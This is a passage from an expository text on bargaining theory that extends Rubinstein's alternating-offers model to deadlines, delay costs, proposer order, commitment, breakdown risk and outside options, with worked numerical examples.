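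The theorem does not extend to three people who must all agree. If whoever refuses makes the next proposal, and the players behave the same way in every round, the shares are close to a third each when δ is close to 1. But Ray gives a construction, due to Maria Herrero and Avner Shaked, in which one player, say Ann, can get everything. If Ann departs from this plan and offers something to Bob and Carol, one of them must get 50 or less. That person refuses, because everyone then expects the refuser to get the whole 100 next round, which is worth more than 50 today whenever δ exceeds 1/2. Bob and Carol accept nothing under the original plan because whoever refuses it still gets nothing.

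This cannot happen with two people. The only person responding to a deviation could already get all 100 by accepting a large enough offer, and a promise of 100 next round is worth no more than 100 now.

### From the ultimatum to rapid offers

The formula (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) includes the ultimatum game as a special case. If δ₂ = 0, the seller's share is 1, whatever her own δ, because an opening offer amounts to an ultimatum when the responder places no value on the next round, even if the rules allow him a counteroffer. If instead δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 0.9, she gets 10 when she opens, as in the two-round game, because the responder knows that she would accept anything in the next round.

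At the other extreme, if both players had a δ of 1, the two indifference conditions would both reduce to x + y = 1, and any division would be an equilibrium. The theorem therefore requires some impatience, as the game with one-sided offers did.

Most haggling allows a counteroffer within minutes, so the important case is the one in which little time passes between offers. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which the players discount the future, and let Δ be the time between offers, so that δ₁ = e^(−r₁Δ) and δ₂ = e^(−r₂Δ). As Δ shrinks to zero, 1 − δ₂ becomes approximately r₂Δ and 1 − δ₁δ₂ becomes approximately (r₁ + r₂)Δ. The Δ cancels, and the seller's share approaches

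r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

In the example with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, r₂ is about 2.05 times r₁, and the price approaches 67.3 as offers become more frequent. If the players make offers ten times as often, a seller who goes first offers 67.4, and a buyer who goes first offers 67.1. In the limit, the advantage of going first disappears, and the split depends only on the players' relative impatience.

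The split depends on the ratio of the two sides' interest rates, so the rates themselves can be tiny. A seller who discounts at 5 per cent a year gets two-thirds of the surplus from a buyer who discounts at 10 per cent, and she would get the same if the rates were 0.5 and 1 per cent. At 5 and 10 per cent, a day's delay would cost each of them about 0.01 out of a surplus of 100. People arguing over whether the price should be 50 or 67 seem unlikely to notice such an amount, let alone compare it accurately with the other side's. The equal split is easier to believe because it requires only that the two sides be in roughly similar positions. Two parties who borrow at the same rate will split the surplus almost equally, whatever that rate is.

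The meaning of a discount factor is also somewhat ambiguous. Binmore and colleagues note that the same preferences over money and time can go with any discount factor between 0 and 1 if the utility scale is adjusted to fit. For example, a buyer whose utility is the square root of his gain, and who discounts utility by a factor of 0.9 per round, is indifferent between 81 now and 100 next round, because √81 = 0.9 × √100. His discount factor for money is therefore 0.81, and he pays 70 to a seller with δ = 0.9 whose utility equals his gain in money. As the time between offers shrinks, the price falls toward 66.7, which is also the Nash solution's price for a buyer with that utility. A fair comparison of two bargainers' patience must therefore be based on how much money each would give up to avoid a delay.

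### When waiting costs a fixed amount

Under discounting, what a player loses by waiting is proportional to what they expect to get. Many losses from haggling are instead the same whatever the player expects to get. A lawyer's hourly fee is the same whether the client is about to win 10 or 90, and a buyer who spends an afternoon haggling in a market loses the same amount of time however much they stand to gain.

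Rubinstein also solved this case. Suppose that each further round costs the seller 1 and the buyer 3, with no discounting, and that the price must lie between 0 and 100. If the buyer expects to pay 60 by refusing and making the next offer, he will accept any price up to 63 now to save the 3. But if the seller can get 63 by waiting for her turn, she won't accept less than 62 in his, because waiting costs her 1. He must therefore offer 62, which means that he would accept 65 in the round before. Each repetition of this reasoning raises the price by 2 until it reaches the limit of 100. When the seller opens, she asks for 100 and the buyer accepts. When he opens, he offers 99.

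If the seller's cost is 3 and the buyer's is 1 instead, the seller gets only 1 when she makes the first offer and nothing when the buyer does. In general, the player with the lower cost gets everything when making the first offer, and everything except that lower cost when the other player does. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a buyer whose cost is 1.01 against the seller's 1.00 does as badly as one whose cost is 50.

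The equal-loss rule explains why discounting and fixed costs give different results. A buyer who discounts loses a tenth of his gain by waiting, so he has less to lose as the price rises. The price stops rising when his loss equals the seller's. With fixed costs of 1 and 3, the losses are never equal, so there is no such price. Rubinstein's general conditions on preferences exclude this case by requiring that the more a player gets, the more compensation he or she needs for a delay.

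If the buyer in this example refused 100, he would buy at 99 in the next round and pay 3 for the delay, leaving him 2 worse off than if he had never met the seller. He would therefore accept even a price of 101 now, but the example assumes that the price cannot exceed 100. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) shows that a player can end up strictly worse off than with no trade, for instance by paying more than the object is worth to him. This happens when a player would rather get nothing now than nothing later, as when he pays for each hour of bargaining. Letting a responder walk away generally removes the trap, because a buyer who can leave has no reason to pay more than 100. Most people in a market can leave, so the trap seems to come from the rule that bargaining can end only in agreement.

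### Equal fixed costs and wasteful delay

Suppose both players lose 10 for each round of delay, whatever the price. The indifference conditions then require only that her price be 10 above his. She can ask for 60 while he offers 50, ask for 100 while he offers 90, or ask for 10 while he offers 0. All of these are subgame perfect equilibria, so when she opens, her payoff can be anything from 10 to 100.

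Some equilibria even waste money. In one, the seller opens by asking for 100, the buyer refuses and offers 50, and the seller accepts. The delay costs each of them 10, so they end up with 40 each, although they could have agreed on 50 each at the start.

In this equilibrium, she doesn't ask for 50 straight away because any demand other than 100 would make both players switch to the equilibrium that is worst for her, in which he expects to get the object for nothing next round. He would then refuse any price above 10, so she could get only 10 by asking for less than 100. She therefore demands 100 and waits. He refuses because accepting gives him nothing and refusing gives him 40. In effect, both players treat an early concession as a sign of weakness, and since both expect this, it is rational for her not to concede.

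For a general cost of delay c, with the surplus scaled to 1, suppose that the buyer and seller agree on a price q in the second round. The seller could get c by deviating, so q − c ≥ c. The buyer would get 0 by accepting her demand for everything, so waiting must give him at least that much, or 1 − q − c ≥ 0. Therefore q must lie between 2c and 1 − c, which is possible only if c is at most 1/3, the bound that Binmore and colleagues give for equilibria with delay.

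They add that the delay need not disappear as the time between offers shrinks. They use this to question the common belief that rational people who know everything about each other must reach an efficient agreement when haggling costs little. But the example depends on exactly equal costs, and any difference restores a single outcome with no delay. I would take it more as evidence of how much the theory relies on a unique equilibrium than as an explanation of why real talks drag on.

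### Impatience that changes with the date

Rubinstein's players dislike a day's delay equally whether it starts today or later. Many real people seem to have a present bias, meaning they dislike a delay more if it starts now. Kodritsch (2012), in *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, finds that if bargainers know their own bias, the equilibrium is still unique and they still agree at once.

Present bias can change the split a great deal. Economists usually model it by multiplying all delayed payoffs by an extra factor β, below 1, in addition to the usual δ. The indifference conditions compare agreeing now with agreeing one round later, so a biased player bargains like someone with a discount factor of βδ. If the buyer has β = 0.9, the seller has no bias, and both have δ = 0.99, the seller gets about 92% of the surplus.

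If only one player has β below 1, faster offers reduce that player's share, because δ approaches 1 while β stays fixed, and the other player's share approaches 100. If both have β = 0.9, whoever makes the first offer keeps an advantage of 52.6 to 47.4 however quickly the offers follow each other. These results assume that someone who dislikes waiting until tomorrow also dislikes waiting ten minutes, which seems doubtful.

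In the opposite pattern, one bargainer minds a round's delay less if it starts now than if it starts in the near future. Kodritsch finds that there can then be many equilibria, some with delay. He notes that recent empirical work had documented such preferences.

### Is an endless horizon a sensible assumption?

The model lets the players bargain forever, which nobody can do in practice. The usual defence of this assumption is that the players agree in the first round anyway, and that the endless horizon only means both sides expect there could be another offer after any refusal.

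The model without a deadline is a good approximation when waiting until the deadline would destroy most of the surplus. If waiting would destroy 95 per cent of it, the last proposer gets at most 52.5 of 100 when offers are rapid, which is close to the 50 that the model predicts. It is the wrong model when the deadline is firm and the players are patient. For example, if two people who discount at 5 per cent a year are negotiating the sale of a house that has to close within a month, more than 99 per cent of the surplus would remain after a month, and the last proposer would get 99.8 of 100.

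Such cases are probably less common than they look, for two reasons. First, the right to make the last offer strengthens a player's position only if both sides know in advance who will have it. Suppose that a fair coin decides who proposes in each round. Before the toss in the final round, each player expects 50. In the round before that, the proposer has to leave the other side 50 discounted by one round, so the price is already close to 50 when δ is close to 1, and it stays there in all earlier rounds. The deadline is as firm as before but hardly affects the price. *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1992) proves a more general result for this coin-toss version, without assuming that players value money in proportion to its amount. As the time between offers shrinks, the payoffs approach a compromise that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had proposed on other grounds.

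The other reason is that many deadlines are empty threats. If the buyer makes a final offer of nothing and the seller refuses it, the surplus is still there. Both would gain by talking again the next morning, and a deadline they set themselves will not stop them. A deadline gives someone the last word only if it comes from outside the bargain, such as a perishable cargo, a court date, or a law that ends the right to sell.

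## Which rules give a bargainer power

A seller who makes every offer gets the whole surplus of 100, and a seller who takes turns with an equally patient buyer gets about half. Both results are special cases of one formula, which assumes that the players know in advance who will propose in each round and share a discount factor δ.

Let v be the seller's share if the players reach round t + 1, so that the buyer's is 1 − v. If the buyer proposes in round t, he offers the seller δv, which is what she could get by refusing. If the seller proposes, she offers him δ(1 − v) and keeps 1 − δ(1 − v), which equals δv + (1 − δ). She therefore gets δv whoever proposes, and proposing gives her an extra 1 − δ, the part of the surplus that a refusal would destroy.

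Seen from round 0, the extra in round t is worth (1 − δ)δᵗ. Adding up these amounts gives

a player's share = (1 − δ) × the sum of δᵗ over the rounds t in which that player proposes.

If the game has no final round, the seller's share is (1 − δ) times the sum of δᵗ over the rounds t in which she proposes. If she proposes in every round, the sum is 1/(1 − δ) and her share is 1. If she proposes in rounds 0, 2, 4 and so on, the sum is 1/(1 − δ²) and her share is 1/(1 + δ). If the game ends after T rounds, refusing the last offer destroys the remaining surplus, so the last proposer also gets δᵀ. With three alternating rounds and δ = 0.9, the opening seller gets 91 out of 100, the same result as backward induction.

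Without a deadline, the weights (1 − δ)δᵗ add up to 1 over all rounds, so a player's share is the weighted fraction of the offers that he or she makes, with early offers counting for more. When δ is close to 1 and the order of proposers follows a repeating pattern, the share is nearly equal to the unweighted fraction.

| Who makes the offers | Seller's share, δ = 0.9 | Seller's share as δ approaches 1 |
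|---|---|---|
| Seller always | 1 | 1 |
| Seller twice, buyer once, repeating | 0.70 | 2/3 |
| Seller and buyer in turn, seller first | 0.53 | 1/2 |
| Seller once, buyer twice, repeating | 0.37 | 1/3 |

### Which splits an order of offers can produce

The derivation assumed that the players would agree in the next round and that they could agree on only one split. Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, proves both for any fixed order of offers, finite or infinite, whether or not it repeats. In one example, player A makes two offers, then B makes three, then A makes the last. A's share is 1 − δ² + δ⁵, or 78.0 out of 100 at δ = 0.9. The formula above gives the same figure, of which 53.1 comes from the last word.

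Mao's theorem also allows the players to differ in patience. During a run of offers by the seller, only the buyer's patience matters. If the buyer would get 80 when his turn comes and his discount factor is 0.9, three seller offers in a row reduce the present value of that 80 to 58.3.

He then finds that choosing the order can produce any split if the two discount factors add up to 1 or more, but almost none if they add up to less than 1. With both at 0.4, a seller who opens gets at least 60 and one who doesn't gets at most 40, so no order can give the seller a share between 40 and 60, such as an equal split. Similar gaps appear inside the remaining ranges.

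The designer of the procedure seems to keep most control over the division when the discount factors add up to just below 1, although Mao infers that the designer may lose almost all of it. The widest gap between achievable shares is only as wide as the shortfall, so if the factors add up to 0.998, the designer can still get within 0.1 of any target when dividing 100. In any case, two people who can exchange offers within a day will have discount factors far above one half, so the sum will be well above 1.

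### When chance picks the proposer

Suppose instead that in every round the seller proposes with probability p and the buyer with probability 1 − p. Let v be her expected share before the draw. She gets δv in any case and the extra 1 − δ with probability p, so

v = δv + p(1 − δ), which gives v = p.

When a random draw picks the proposer each round, the seller's expected share of the surplus equals p, her chance of proposing, whatever the discount factor δ. At p = 1 she gets the whole surplus, as in the ultimatum game, and at p = 1/2 she expects half. The actual price still depends on the draw. With a surplus of 100, p = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, she asks for 73 when she proposes, and the buyer offers 63 when he does.

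*Stochastic Orders of Proposing Players in Bargaining* (Houba, 2005) treats alternating, one-sided and random offers as cases of a single model and shows that each is equivalent to alternating offers with adjusted discount factors. A responder's adjusted factor reflects how much he loses by waiting until he becomes the proposer, which may take several rounds. If a fair coin picks the proposer each round and δ = 0.9, the adjusted factor is 0.82. A buyer who never proposes has a factor of zero, like the responder in an ultimatum game.

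If the players discount at different rates, r₁ for the seller and r₂ for the buyer, her share approaches

pr₂ / (pr₂ + (1 − p)r₁)

as the time between rounds shrinks. With a fair coin, this is the same split as under alternating offers. If the seller discounts at 5 per cent a year against the buyer's 10 but proposes only a third of the time, she gets half. Being twice as patient makes up exactly for having half as many turns.

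Rapid offers remove the advantage of going first in these cases, because the other player will soon have a turn. The advantage lasts in another case Houba considers, where one player keeps the right to propose until chance passes it to the other. If the surplus loses value at 5 per cent a month and the right changes hands every ten months on average, the player who starts with the right gets 60, however rapid the offers.

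### How fast each side can answer

Alternating offers can also favour one side if the two take different amounts of time to reply. Suppose both discount at the rate r, and after refusing an offer the seller needs a time a to make a new one, while the buyer needs a time b. A player deciding whether to refuse cares about their own reply time, so the earlier formula for alternating offers still holds, with e^(−ra) as the seller's discount factor and e^(−rb) as the buyer's. When both times are short, the seller's share is close to b/(a + b). If she needs one hour and he needs three, she gets about three quarters of the surplus.

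If she can answer instantly (a = 0), she gets the whole surplus, even if he needs only a minute to answer and makes the first offer. She loses nothing by rejecting his offer because she can make a counteroffer immediately, but if he rejects hers, he has to wait a minute to counter. If both can answer instantly, any split is possible, as it is between two perfectly patient players.

This is hard to believe as a description of haggling. At 10 per cent a year, an hour's delay costs about a tenth of a cent on a gain of 100. The buyer ends up paying 100 because he reasons through a long series of concessions, each smaller than what he would lose by waiting and most smaller than any coin.

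### When money comes in whole cents

A smallest coin blocks that reasoning, and it also undermines the equal split. The earlier plan, in which both players always propose a price of 30 and refuse anything worse, failed because the seller could ask for slightly more. If prices come in whole cents, she has to ask for at least 30.01. With an hour between offers and interest at 10 per cent a year, waiting costs the buyer less than a tenth of a cent on his gain of 70. He does better to refuse and buy at 30 an hour later, so his threat to refuse is credible. The same argument supports any other price. In general, it works when the coin is larger than the interest lost on the whole sum by waiting one round, so a δ above 0.99 is enough for a dollar divided in whole cents.

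Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, calculate that if players discount at 10 per cent a year and offers are a day apart, any division of a sum up to $36.50 is an equilibrium. The limit rises to $876 with an hour between offers and to $52,576 with a minute. Below these limits, the players may also agree only after a long delay, because each expects that deviating from the plan would lead to an equilibrium in which the deviator gets nothing.

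When offers must be in whole cents, a distant deadline is as good for the last proposer as a near one. The last proposer can be sure of at least 99.99 in the final round. In the round before, that player rejects anything less, since waiting costs less than a cent, and the same holds in every earlier round. With perfectly divisible money, the effect of a deadline fades as it gets further away.

If the time between offers stays fixed, the equilibrium split approaches Rubinstein's as the smallest coin shrinks. The gap between a player's best and worst equilibrium payoffs is less than the coin's value divided by 1 − δ. With hourly offers, this bound is $876, which is negligible in the sale of a company but more than the whole surplus in the example.

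Van Damme and colleagues conclude that Rubinstein's model is unbalanced, because it includes the tiny loss from a minute's delay but ignores the equally tiny effect of money having a smallest unit. Binmore and colleagues reply that the model's relevance depends on whether bargainers measure time or money more finely, and they judge that it is usually money. If lost interest is the only loss from delay, van Damme and colleagues seem to be right for small sums and quick offers. But interest may be the smallest part of that loss. If each refusal carries a 1 in 1,000 risk that the deal falls through, the expected loss on a gain of 50 is about 5 cents, and a cent is then small enough for Rubinstein's argument to work roughly as before.

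### Commitments that last one round

In the protocols discussed so far, no bargainer could make a binding promise to refuse an offer they would later prefer to accept. Schelling described how people try to make such promises. For example, union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that anything under $2 would be a failure, so that the officials could not accept less even if they wanted to.

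Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, add commitment to the alternating-offers protocol. Before each offer, both players simultaneously commit to the smallest share they will accept. Each then sees the other's commitment, which binds for that round only. Committing has a small cost that rises with the share. The players are like delegates who receive new instructions before every meeting.

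With a single round, the responder gets everything. The proposer can make any offer she likes without committing, so she avoids the cost of commitment. The buyer, as responder, commits to accept nothing less than the whole surplus, which is in effect an ultimatum. The proposer then gets nothing whether or not she offers it to him, and she offers it under a tie-breaking rule, as in the ultimatum game.

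With many rounds and a negligible cost of committing, the first proposer gets δ/(1 + δ) of the surplus and the responder gets 1/(1 + δ), the reverse of the usual shares. When δ = 0.9 and the surplus is 100, a seller who makes the first offer gets 47.4. If the players failed to agree, she would be the responder in the next round and get 52.6, which is worth 47.4 today, so the buyer commits to leave her exactly 47.4. If the players can commit only in the first round and then bargain in the ordinary way, the buyer gets more, 57.4.

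As δ approaches 1, the shares approach one half whether or not the players can commit, so the reversal matters mainly when there are few rounds or long waits between them. The reversal also requires both players to know who will propose. If the buyer had any chance of making the offer, the seller would also have a reason to commit.

How long a commitment lasts matters because short commitments change who gets the surplus, while lasting ones may destroy it. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, commitments survive a failed negotiation, and each side does best to insist on the whole surplus, so bargaining can end in conflict. Crawford's 1982 model lets players back down at a cost they don't know when they commit. Binmore and colleagues report that an impasse can then occur, and that raising that cost need not make one less likely.

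### Offers made at the same time

In 1953 Nash proposed a game in which both players name their demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to no more than 100, each player gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Demands of 30 and 70 form an equilibrium, and so does any other pair that adds up to 100. Neither player responds to an offer, so there are no empty threats for subgame perfection to rule out.

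Nash narrowed down the possible divisions by supposing that the players are slightly unsure how large the surplus is. Asking for one more cent then raises the risk that the demands add up to more than the surplus. The risk rises equally whoever asks, but the player with the larger demand has more to lose. Both players can be content only if their demands are equal or, when their attitudes to risk differ, close to the Nash bargaining solution.

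Rasmusen (2020, *Back to Bargaining Basics*) uses the same logic in a simpler game. Each player chooses a level of toughness, the surplus is divided in proportion to it, and bargaining breaks down with a probability equal to the total toughness divided by 12. In the only equilibrium, both choose 3. They split the surplus equally if they agree, but half the time they don't. If the probability of breakdown rises more steeply at high levels of total toughness, the split remains equal and the chance of failure can be made as small as one likes.

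A second chance to agree does not always help. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, lets players try once more if their offers are incompatible. Many outcomes are subgame perfect, so he applies a stricter test, forward induction, which assumes that a player who turns down a good deal expects a better one. Among the outcomes that waste nothing, only those that give each player more than a share δ of the surplus pass, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.4, each player must get between 40% and 60%. With δ above one half, no such split exists, so patient players must sometimes waste part of the surplus. The result doesn't carry over to three rounds, because the other player can no longer tell from a refusal in which later round the player means to hold out.

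### Bargaining without a timetable

People who haggle over a price do not usually make offers in a fixed order. Binmore and colleagues ask why someone who has just refused an offer would wait for the next round before naming another price. They respond by studying what happens as the wait shrinks to zero, which they say weakens the objection. This answers the complaint about waiting, but the players still take turns.

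*A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers* (Perry and Reny, 1993) replaces fixed turns with a rule that players can make offers whenever they wish, but must wait a fixed time between their own offers. If players can react arbitrarily quickly, every subgame perfect equilibrium resembles Rubinstein's and wastes none of the surplus. If reacting takes time, agreement may come late, and the possible delay grows with the reaction time. Rubinstein's result therefore doesn't need a fixed order of offers, but the waiting rule still matters because it always gives the other player a chance to respond.

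Bargaining power also depends on whether the players know how much time is left. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), only one side makes offers before a deadline. That side would normally get the whole surplus, but a responder who loses track of time gains bargaining power.

Another way to drop the timetable is to let chances to make an offer arrive at random times. Ambrus and Lu (2013) study this in *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining* for groups of any size with a deadline, and find that expected payoffs are unique when behaviour ignores past rejections. For two equally patient players and a very distant deadline, the random-proposer argument gives the split. If the seller's chances arrive five times as often as the buyer's, she gets close to five-sixths of the surplus when the players lose little by waiting. If a marketplace lets only sellers name prices, the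 buyer never gets to make an offer, so the seller gets the whole surplus.

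## Delay, breakdown and outside options

Suppose the buyer could get a similar object elsewhere for 70, and so gain 30 without the seller. With 30 as his disagreement payoff, Nash's formula gives him 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65, so he pays the seller only 35. Whether he can get the price that low depends on how he would obtain the 30.

In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues separate three things a bargainer may fall back on:

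- An impasse payoff is what a player receives while the talks drag on. The buyer might have the use of a neighbour's machine until he owns one himself.
- A breakdown payoff is what a player gets if some outside event ends the talks, such as a new law or a fire.
- An outside option is what a player gets by choosing to leave.

Models of wage negotiations commonly put the outside option into Nash's formula without regard to timing. Under alternating offers, the payoffs during delay and after a breakdown belong in the formula, but the outside option usually doesn't.

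### How impatience leads to the Nash solution

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two versions of alternating offers, one in which players want to agree because they are impatient and another in which they want to agree because talks may break down. Each version has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible.

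The reason is short enough to give in full for impatience. Let the players get utilities u₁ (seller) and u₂ (buyer) when she proposes, and v₁ and v₂ when he proposes. Both discount by δ per round and get nothing until they agree. Each proposer leaves the responder just willing to accept, so

u₂ = δv₂ and v₁ = δu₁.

It follows that u₁u₂ = δu₁v₂ = v₁v₂, so the two proposals have the same Nash product. Because each player does better under their own proposal, the proposals must lie on opposite sides of the agreement with the largest product. As δ approaches 1, they move together and therefore converge to that agreement.

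With δ = 0.9, the earlier buyer whose utility is the square root of his gain pays 70.1 when the seller opens and 63.1 when he opens. The product of the two sides' utilities, p × √(100 − p), is 383.3 at both prices. It peaks at 384.9 when the price is 66.7, which both prices approach as δ approaches 1.

If the players discount at different rates, r₁ and r₂, the two proposals give the same value of u₁^(1/r₁) × u₂^(1/r₂). Economists call the agreement that maximises this product an asymmetric Nash solution, and the exponents bargaining powers. When utility equals money, this agreement gives the seller r₂/(r₁ + r₂), the share found earlier for rapid offers.

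The resemblance to Nash's theory is partly formal, because Nash's utilities describe attitudes to gambles, whereas the utilities here describe attitudes to waiting. A discount factor depends on the utility scale, so a suitable scale turns the asymmetric solution back into the symmetric one.

Now let the buyer borrow the neighbour's machine for as long as the talks last, and suppose that the loan would be worth 30 to him if it went on for ever. Scale the surplus to 1 and write d for 0.3. If he refuses an offer, he gets (1 − δ)d from the machine during the round and then proposes. With x and y again as the seller's and the buyer's shares when proposing, the indifference conditions are

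1 − x = (1 − δ)d + δy and 1 − y = δx,

which give x = (1 − d)/(1 + δ). The seller's share is 36.8 at δ = 0.9 and approaches 35 as offers become rapid, so the buyer's gain approaches 65. That is Nash's formula with 30 as the disagreement payoff. Waiting costs the buyer only a fraction of what he would gain beyond the 30, because he has the machine in the meantime.

### When the talks may collapse

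Suppose instead that neither player minds waiting, but each refusal carries a probability p that the talks end for good, leaving the seller with nothing and the buyer with d = 30. The buyer's payoff from refusing is then pd + (1 − p)y, and the seller's is (1 − p)x. These are the same equations as before, with 1 − p in place of δ. If p is 10 per cent, the seller again gets 36.8 when she opens. As p approaches zero, the buyer's gain approaches 65, or 80 if he would get 60 after a breakdown.

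At a price of 50, the seller would lose 50 if the talks collapsed and the buyer would lose only 20, so the buyer has less to lose by refusing. Their losses are equal when the price falls to 35. In this version utilities do measure attitudes to gambles, as in Nash's paper.

Real bargainers usually face both delay and the risk that talks collapse. Let λ be the rate at which talks collapse, r a player's discount rate, and b that player's breakdown payoff. The survey shows that the player's disagreement payoff is λb/(λ + r) and the player's bargaining power is 1/(λ + r). If λ and r are both 10 per cent a year, the buyer's disagreement payoff is half his breakdown payoff of 30, and he gains 57.5.

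When bargaining lasts days, the risk that talks collapse probably matters far more than interest. If neither side has a fallback and only impatience matters, a seller who discounts at 5 per cent a year gets two-thirds of the surplus when the buyer discounts at 10 per cent. Adding a 1 per cent daily risk of collapse, an annual rate of about 365 per cent, makes their bargaining power almost equal and cuts her share to 50.3 per cent. This risk is a better reason to expect roughly equal splits than the assumption that both sides face the same interest rate, because it threatens both equally.

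### The outside option principle

If a buyer and seller dividing a surplus of 100 would otherwise expect about 50 each, the buyer gains nothing from being able to leave for 30 whenever he refuses an offer. He would lose 20 by leaving, and the seller knows it, so his threat isn't credible. He still gets about 50, rather than the 65 he would get if they split the remaining 70 equally after giving him his 30. If he could get 60 elsewhere, he would leave rather than accept 50, so the seller has to offer him 60, but no more.

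The outside option principle generalizes this result. An outside option changes the split only if it is worth more than the player would get by bargaining without it, and the player then gets exactly its value. To prove this, let e be the value of the buyer's option, with the surplus scaled to 1, and let δ be both players' discount factor. The buyer may leave only after refusing an offer from the seller. Without the option, he would get δ/(1 + δ) when the seller makes the first offer.

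If the buyer's outside option e is below δ/(1 + δ), the strategies from the game without that option still form an equilibrium, because refusing and then proposing is worth more to him than leaving. If e is above δ/(1 + δ), the seller asks for 1 − e. When the buyer proposes, he offers her δ(1 − e) and keeps 1 − δ(1 − e). Refusing her offer and staying to make his own would therefore be worth δ − δ² + δ²e to him, which is less than e exactly when e exceeds δ/(1 + δ). He would leave instead, so she can treat her offer as an ultimatum. With δ = 0.9 and an outside option of 60 from a surplus of 100, staying is worth 57.6.

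The argument used earlier for alternating offers also rules out any other equilibrium. Again, m and M are a proposer's lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs, with subscript 1 for the seller and 2 for the buyer.

1. The buyer accepts anything better than both of his alternatives, so m₁ ≥ 1 − max(δM₂, e).

2. He refuses anything worse than either of them, so M₁ ≤ 1 − max(δm₂, e).

3. The seller has no option. As before, M₂ ≤ 1 − δm₁ and m₂ ≥ 1 − δM₁.

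4. Take e above δ/(1 + δ). Step 2 gives M₁ ≤ 1 − e. If δM₂ were larger than e, steps 1 and 3 would give m₁ ≥ 1/(1 + δ), which is more than 1 − e. Her lowest payoff would then exceed her highest, which is impossible. So δM₂ is at most e, and step 1 gives m₁ ≥ 1 − e. She gets exactly 1 − e.

5. Take e below δ/(1 + δ). Steps 1 and 3 give m₁ ≥ 1/(1 + δ), whichever alternative is better for the buyer. Steps 2 and 3 give M₁ ≤ 1/(1 + δ). She gets exactly what she would get if he had no option.

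The table shows the buyer's gain, out of 100, when the seller makes the first offer. The rows for alternating offers assume that the players are patient and, where talks can collapse, that the risk of collapse after each refusal is very small.

| Protocol | No fallback | Fallback of 30 | Fallback of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes one final offer | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Alternating offers, buyer may leave after refusing | 50 | 50 | 60 |
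| Alternating offers, chance may end the talks | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Alternating offers, buyer has an income during the talks | 50 | 65 | 80 |

Raising the responder's fallback from 30 to 31 increases his payoff by 1 in an ultimatum game. In alternating-offers bargaining, it increases his payoff by half as much if he receives the fallback during delay or after a chance breakdown, and not at all if he has to choose to leave the bargaining to get it.

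The effect of the seller's scrap value of 20 depends on when she can get it. If she gets the 20 only when talks collapse by accident, the price is 60, as Nash's formula predicted. If she can scrap the object whenever she refuses an offer, the price stays at 50, because selling at that price is better for her than scrapping it.

When a player has several fallbacks, the survey's rule is to calculate the Nash payoff from delay and breakdown first, then compare the outside option with it. A buyer with a borrowed machine worth 30 already gains 65, so an outside option of 60 adds nothing. If both players' outside options exceed what they would get by bargaining, there is no agreement.

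An outside option worth less than the deal can still affect it if a player's income during the talks will run out. In Barth (1991), *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, a union receives strike pay for a limited time and can then only bargain without income or leave. Suppose that the union and the firm are dividing 100, that strike pay would be worth 40 if it lasted for ever, and that the workers could get 60 elsewhere. With endless strike pay they would get 70. Once the pay stops, the option binds and they get 60. The wage agreed at the start is a weighted average of 70 and 60, where the weight on 60 is the present value of 1 received when the pay stops. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a year of strike pay raises the wage only from 60 to about 60.5, so the union would need many years of it to get much closer to 70.

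### Leaving after the other side refuses

In the proof, the buyer can leave only after hearing an offer from the seller, so she always has a last chance to keep him. According to the survey, this captures traditional face-to-face bargaining. Avner Shaked considered markets in which people make binding deals quickly over the telephone, where a player can make an offer, hear a refusal and hang up. He found that the game can then have many equilibria, because the players may or may not believe a claim that an offer is final.

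In an example with δ = 0.9, a buyer with an outside option of 60 can now leave only after the seller refuses one of his offers. In one equilibrium, he offers a price of 0 when it is his turn and leaves if she refuses. She accepts, since refusing gets her nothing. Both players expect that if he stayed after a refusal, she would treat him as someone who does not carry out his threats, and he would gain only 70 at his next turn, two rounds later. That is worth 56.7 now, less than the 60 he gets by leaving.

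The equilibrium that gives him 70 rests on the opposite expectation. If she refuses his offer, he expects to do as well by staying as by leaving, so he stays. She can therefore refuse without losing him, and he has to offer her 30. His gain can be anywhere from 70 to 100 when he makes the first offer, and from 63 to 90 when she does. With very rapid offers, both ranges stretch from 60 to 100, so the price can be anything from 0 to 40.

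The principle still holds in part. An option worth less than δ²/(1 + δ), about 43 in this example, has no effect, because staying is better than leaving whatever the players expect. If it is worth more than δ², or 81, leaving is always credible, and the buyer takes the whole 100 when he proposes. As offers become more rapid, the lower limit approaches 50 and the upper limit approaches 100, so between patient players the price is undetermined whenever the option is worth more than half of the surplus.

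Timing matters in another way if the players act simultaneously. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Prouix and colleagues, 1995) examines a game in which one player claims a share while the other either claims a share or takes an outside option. If the claims add up to less than the surplus, the players divide the remainder equally, and if they add up to more, both get nothing. Suppose the buyer's outside option is worth 60. If he expects the seller to claim 40, he can claim 60 and lose nothing by staying. If he fears that she will claim 45, he should leave, and she gets nothing. She can't win him back by lowering her claim, because she learns of his decision too late.

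The outside option principle applies to a player who has an alternative of fixed, known value and must hear an offer before leaving. When the alternative is a rival buyer, its value also depends on bargaining. Abreu and Manea (2025) show in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* that subgame perfection then allows prices both above and below the one the principle predicts.

### When the dispute is itself a game

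The borrowed machine gave the buyer a fixed income during the talks, but often what each side gets depends on how both behave while they disagree. For example, a firm and a supplier renegotiating a contract can keep cooperating or obstruct each other. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, added such behavior to the alternating-offers model. The players bargain over a surplus that arrives every round, and after each refusal they play a one-shot game that determines their payoffs for that round.

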